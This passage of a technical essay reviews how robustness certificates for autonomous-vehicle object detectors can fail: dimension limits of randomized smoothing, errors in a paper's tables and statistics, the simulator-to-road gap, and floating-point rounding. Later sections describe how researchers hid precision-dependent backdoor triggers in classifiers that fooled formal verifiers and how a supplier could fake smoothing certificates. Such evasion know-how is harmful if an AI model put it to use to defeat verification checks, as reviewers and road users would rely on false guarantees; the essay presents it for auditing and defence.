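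Voxel-based detectors would make the problem worse, because the derivatives at a LiDAR point's recorded position contain no information about the nearby cell walls, even though noise of 25 centimetres moves 95 per cent of points across one. The method also needs access to the network's derivatives and final layer, so it loses the main advantage of a wrapper. Lin and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and Seferis and colleagues tested only classifiers and LLaVA in their two papers, so neither approach was tested on object detection or sensor fusion in these papers.

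### Certified distances and image size

Faster hardware can't remove a limit that several groups proved in 2020. It depends on how one measures the size of a change $\delta$ to an input of $d$ numbers. The general measure is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the Euclidean distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change has more influence on the distance, and in the limit $p = \infty$ the distance is the size of that change alone. This limit describes an attacker who may alter every pixel by a tiny amount.

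*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for $p > 2$ and a wide class of noise distributions, the largest $\ell_p$ distance that smoothing can certify shrinks with the input dimension $d$ in proportion to $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$. For $p = \infty$ this is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate, so other noise in this class can improve the distance by only a constant factor. Greg Yang and colleagues found a similar limit for certificates based only on the vote shares. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that the noise needed to certify a fixed change per pixel must grow with the size of the image, until it obscures the image's content.

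Changing all $d$ values by $\epsilon$ moves the image by a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For Gaussian noise, the table therefore gives $0.59/\sqrt{d}$ in steps of 1/255, where 0.59 is the largest distance that the wrapper can certify with noise of 0.25 and 1,000 copies.

| Colour image | Values | Certifiable change to every value, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 87 pixels, as in *COMMIT* | 16,704 | 1.16 |
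| 375 × 1,242 pixels, as in KITTI | 1.4 million | 0.13 |
| One megapixel | 3 million | 0.09 |

At KITTI's resolution, the wrapper couldn't certify even the smallest possible change to every pixel, however good the detector is.

Euclidean distance has no such general limit. For $p = 2$, the bound quoted in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) works out to about $5\sigma$ for any image size, because the typical length of Gaussian noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$ and cancels the bound's $1/\sqrt{d}$ factor. A particular classifier can still do worse as the dimension grows. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the example of a class that occupies a ball. In 30 dimensions, even the point at the centre loses its certificate once the noise reaches 0.184, because most noisy copies then land outside the ball.

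Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter argued for smoothing at high resolution because larger images can tolerate more noise, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts. Averaging blocks of 9 by 9 pixels reduces independent noise ninefold, so a detector could work with noise of 2.25 on the large image about as well as with 0.25 on the small one. The certifiable change per pixel would then stay roughly constant, but averaging removes detail. Shrinking a KITTI image to the number of pixels in the *COMMIT* experiments would leave a car 50 metres away with about seven pixels.

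The rotation certificates also depend on resolution, although they use Euclidean distance. A KITTI image has 84 times as many pixels as the *COMMIT* images, so the same turn of the car changes it about nine times as much by that measure. A step that changed the small image by 0.10 would change the large one by 0.91, or 3.7 standard deviations at noise of 0.25, which is beyond the largest certifiable shift. Steps nine times finer would compensate, but would raise the number of runs per scene from 600,000 to about 5.5 million, each on a much larger image.

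## Checking a reported certificate

Huang and colleagues summarize their rotation results by reporting that, for turns of up to 30 degrees, they certified confident detection in all 62 scenes and an IoU of at least 0.5 in 53.23 per cent of them. A reviewer should first check which system such a claim describes. In this case, no detector in the study reaches both figures. The detection figure is for FocalsConv, which has no IoU certificate at that range, and the IoU figure is for CLOCs, which has detection certificates in only half of the scenes.

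### The system, the disturbances and the property

The reviewer also needs to know whether the vehicle will run the smoothed detector. If the manufacturer removed the smoothing wrapper to save computing time, the guarantee would no longer apply. Without the wrapper, CLOCs is known to fail at some angle in nearly every scene.

The next things to check are the perturbation set and the property. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on formal methods for neural networks (ISO, 2023), requires any claim that an output stays stable to state at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property expected. A certified rate reported without an angle range and a threshold does not meet this requirement. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the claims concern the same inputs and the same objective.

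The proportion of scenes certified depends heavily on the IoU threshold. According to the appendix to *COMMIT*, CLOCs has IoU certificates at 30 degrees in 98.39 per cent of scenes for a threshold of 0.3, in 53.23 per cent for 0.5 and in none for 0.8. For turns of up to 10 degrees, FocalsConv drops from 100 per cent at 0.3 to zero at 0.5. A threshold that first appears together with the results is a bad sign. The draft standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), requires assessors to fix the threshold before the test.

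### How sure each certificate is

A smoothing certificate can be wrong by chance, so the reviewer should check whether the stated confidence applies to one bound, one scene or the whole table. Huang and colleagues report 95 per cent confidence for each scene. If that level is correct, an average of up to 3.1 certificates in 62 scenes could be false.

The procedure is much more reliable than that. A scene gets a detection certificate only if all 600 intervals pass, including the one with the lowest true limit. A false certificate therefore requires an error in that interval, and the probability of such an error is at most 0.05/600, or 0.008 per cent. The chance of any false detection certificate among 62 scenes is at most 0.5 per cent. An IoU certificate uses 14 limits per interval, so the corresponding bounds are 0.12 per cent per scene and 7.2 per cent for the whole table.

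All this assumes that the program picks the right rank among the noisy copies. The pseudocode in the appendix, taken literally, picks the wrong one. For the lower limit, it uses the rank at which the binomial distribution reaches $1-\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. With 1,000 copies and a shift of 0.5, that gives roughly the 364th smallest confidence instead of the 254th, and the 364th lies above the true percentile almost every time. This may only be a mistake in the write-up. The reviewer can check by asking which rank the program used in one interval.

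The stated confidence covers only the random draws, so the reviewer should list the unproved assumptions separately. For the turning car, these assumptions include the fine partition assumption about the angles between grid points and some way of pairing the LiDAR points. A paper that lists no assumptions has probably overlooked one, usually that arithmetic is exact.

### Arithmetic checks on the tables

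Readers can spot some errors without access to the program. For example, the certified rate cannot exceed the rate under attack for the same smoothed detector, except when a certificate is false, which is rare. The main tables in *COMMIT* contain 100 pairs of these rates, and 99 meet this limit. The exception is MVX-Net's detection rate at 30 degrees, which is 99.71 per cent certified and 93.55 per cent under attack.

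With 62 scenes, every rate must also be a multiple of 1/62, but 99.71 per cent is not. No other rate in the main tables fails this check.

The appendix repeats many of the results, and some of them differ.

| Percentage of scenes | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net, detection certified, 30° | 99.71 | 50.00 |
| MVX-Net, detection under attack, 30° | 93.55 | 3.23 |
| MVX-Net, IoU under attack, 30° | 100 | 72.58 |
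| SECOND, IoU under attack, 10 to 15 m | 80.65 | 100 |

The appendix figures for MVX-Net's detection are possible shares of 62 scenes, but they contradict each other even more. If they were right, at least 29 scenes would have a certificate even though the search had found a bad angle. This is probably a copying mistake, because all 15 of MVX-Net's detection rates under attack are the same with and without smoothing. The other two rows affect how to read the zeros in the IoU results. If the appendix is right, MVX-Net can have at most 45 scenes with a robust IoU under rotation, rather than 62, while SECOND could have up to 62 under displacement, rather than 50.

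Recalculating reported differences can also reveal inconsistencies. Huang and colleagues state that fusion improves certified detection under rotation by 25.19 points. If they are comparing FocalsConv's 100 per cent with MonoCon's 75.81 per cent, the gain is 24.19 points. They give the largest gain as 48.39 points in the abstract but report one of 53.23 in the text. At 25 degrees, CLOCs leads both single-sensor detectors by even more, 67.74 points on IoU.

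These look like reporting errors. They don't affect the theorem, because its proof doesn't use the measurements. CLOCs' certified rates in the two main tests agree with the appendix, but MVX-Net's detection rates under rotation shouldn't count as evidence until someone corrects them.

### What 62 scenes can tell

Even a correct rate only estimates how often the detector would be certified in other scenes. If the 62 scenes were independent random draws from some kind of traffic, 33 certificates would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 40 to 66 per cent. A result of 62 out of 62 would still be compatible with a true rate of 94 per cent, and zero out of 62 with a true rate of almost 6 per cent.

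The real uncertainty is larger because the scenes come from only 15 places. In the extreme case where all scenes at each place have the same outcome, there are effectively 15 observations. Success at all 15 places would then be compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent. Success at eight, the closest equivalent to CLOCs' 53 per cent, would give an interval from 27 to 79 per cent.

Comparisons between detectors have the same weakness. The 24.19-point gain is 15 scenes in which FocalsConv has a detection certificate and MonoCon doesn't. Four of the places supply ten scenes each, so those 15 scenes could all come from two places. A reviewer should ask for the results by place, and be wary of any table that gives two decimals for 62 scenes without an interval.

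### From the simulator to the road

Intervals of this kind do not account for the difference between simulated and real driving. All five detectors reached an average precision of 100 per cent on the simulated test frames. On real KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, MonoCon reached 19.03 per cent, SECOND 78.43 and the three fusion detectors between 80.67 and 85.9. The simulated task is much easier, especially for MonoCon, which uses only a camera.

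The simulated training frames and the 62 scenes also come from the same CARLA map, Town01. ISO asks in its draft that the content of test data be independent of the training data as far as practical. Certificates from a second map would be better evidence and would take little effort to produce.

The images measure only 64 by 87 pixels, and the guarantee covers a single car ahead that either turns or changes its distance. Separate certificates for turning and for distance don't cover a lane change, in which the car turns, moves sideways and often changes its distance at the same time.

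The appendix defends the use of CARLA on the grounds that robustness researchers use it widely and that an earlier study found detectors' performance there to be in line with the real world. This is reasonable support for using CARLA to find weaknesses, but MonoCon's drop from 100 to 19 per cent is a strong reason not to assume the same rates on real roads. The appendix also says that tests on real vehicles are in progress and are time-consuming but free of technical obstacles. That is too optimistic for certification, because the procedure needs sensor data with the car at about 600 angles in an otherwise unchanged scene. Collecting the data might be possible with a turntable on a closed track, but not in ordinary traffic.

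### Rounding errors in direct verification

Exact arithmetic is the assumption most likely to go unmentioned. Proofs usually treat a network's values as real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in both. The same weights can therefore produce different outputs on different computers.

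Rounding error can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented cases in which two verifiers gave false guarantees. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked models that nobody had tampered with. They looked for inputs just inside the certified distance that changed the label, and succeeded in up to 15 per cent of cases for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. That figure relies on the computed distance, which rounding can make too small. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance instead, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified distance is not a reliable fix, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds lower limits down and upper limits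 up.

That protects the verifier's own calculation, but the vehicle may still calculate differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish correctly bounding a network's exact mathematical output from bounding what the deployed network computes. To show the difference, they hid a trigger in a digit classifier. One version of the trigger adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, and then subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If the computer adds the huge number first, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0, which switches the network to wrong answers.

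A simpler trigger, which reacts to numerical precision, left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11 per cent in one precision and cut it to 0.11 per cent in the other. The study tested ten verifier configurations, three of which used β-CROWN, a core part of the competition winner alpha-beta-CROWN. All ten missed both triggers. None of the eight computing environments tested set off the trigger with the 512 ones, so that result is evidence of a gap in the proofs more than of a practical attack.

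Even a certifier with a formally verified implementation can issue false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied one that calculates in exact fractions. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the large numbers magnified the floating-point rounding errors about a million times. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 digit images, and for 24 of them a search found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, the search refuted 7.9 per cent of the certificates.

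The same search found no false certificates for the three unaltered networks at the usual distances. Rounding is therefore a minor concern when the supplier is honest and the weights are ordinary, but a serious one if the supplier has a reason to cheat.

Murray also provides a fix, a certifier that calculates how far rounding can move the output for any input within the certified distance and requires that much extra margin. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested, but it handles only plain networks of fully connected layers. Szász and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should always calculate in one fixed order and that the verifier should copy that order, along with the precision and rounding rules, but they offer no finished tool.

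A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that general software verifiers are far from able to do this. On 912 tasks, without extra models of the mathematical library, the tool CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 tasks.

Rounding affected scoring in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be scored as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if it also meets the output conditions exactly in a fixed version of the software that runs the network. The reviewer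 of a proof should ask which software, precision and hardware it applies to. A proof said to apply to any software, precision and hardware probably concerns only the mathematical network.

### Rounding errors in smoothing

The smoothing theorem holds for any base system, so rounding inside the detector does no harm as long as the vehicle runs exactly the same detector. The problem is rounding when the noise is added. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrate this with a single number as input. Their base classifier subtracts $a = 210/255$ from the noisy number, adds it back and checks whether the result exactly equals the noisy number. The check succeeds for practically every noisy copy if the original input was $a$, but for only 46 per cent of copies if it was 0, because rounding affects the last digits differently.

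With noise of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, standard smoothing certifies the answer "yes" up to a distance of 1.26 from $a$. But the majority answer at the input 0, which is only 0.82 away, is "no". The theorem relies on nearby inputs producing largely the same noisy copies. After rounding, the copies of two similar images can be almost entirely different, because each of several thousand values carries a trace of the image it came from.

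A dishonest company could use this to fake certificates for a known set of test images. Voráček and Hein compare such a company to the car makers whose software recognised emissions tests. A reviewer can make such fraud harder by choosing scenes that the supplier has never seen.

Their repair also closes the loophole by rounding each noisy pixel to the steps of an ordinary image file, which removes the traces. To avoid errors in the random number generator, the program draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and a precisely calculated table of probabilities. In the example, the certified distance shrinks to 0.6, which is correct. For ordinary image classifiers, the certified rates barely changed. With noise of 0.5, the original and repaired methods both certified 50.2 per cent of small photographs up to a distance of 0.5. The time per photograph rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds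 when the program reused the same noise for every photograph, and to 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise each time.

The tests cover only images, and LiDAR coordinates have no natural steps. An engineer could round the coordinates to whole millimetres, which is 250 times finer than noise of 25 centimetres, and apply the same method. Voráček and Hein also extend the method to inputs without fixed steps, but describe that case as more involved.

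The requirement that the vehicle run the same detector is strict, because even a change in batch size can alter how a detector behaves. In tests by Szász and colleagues, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to switch a hidden trigger on or off. An engineer who certifies with large batches on a data-centre processor and then uses small batches in the car may be running a slightly different base system. ISO's draft requires assessments of such a move to consider changes in numerical precision and in the order of operations. The safest evidence for a smoothed detector is a certification run on the vehicle's own computer, with the same precision and batch size as on the road.
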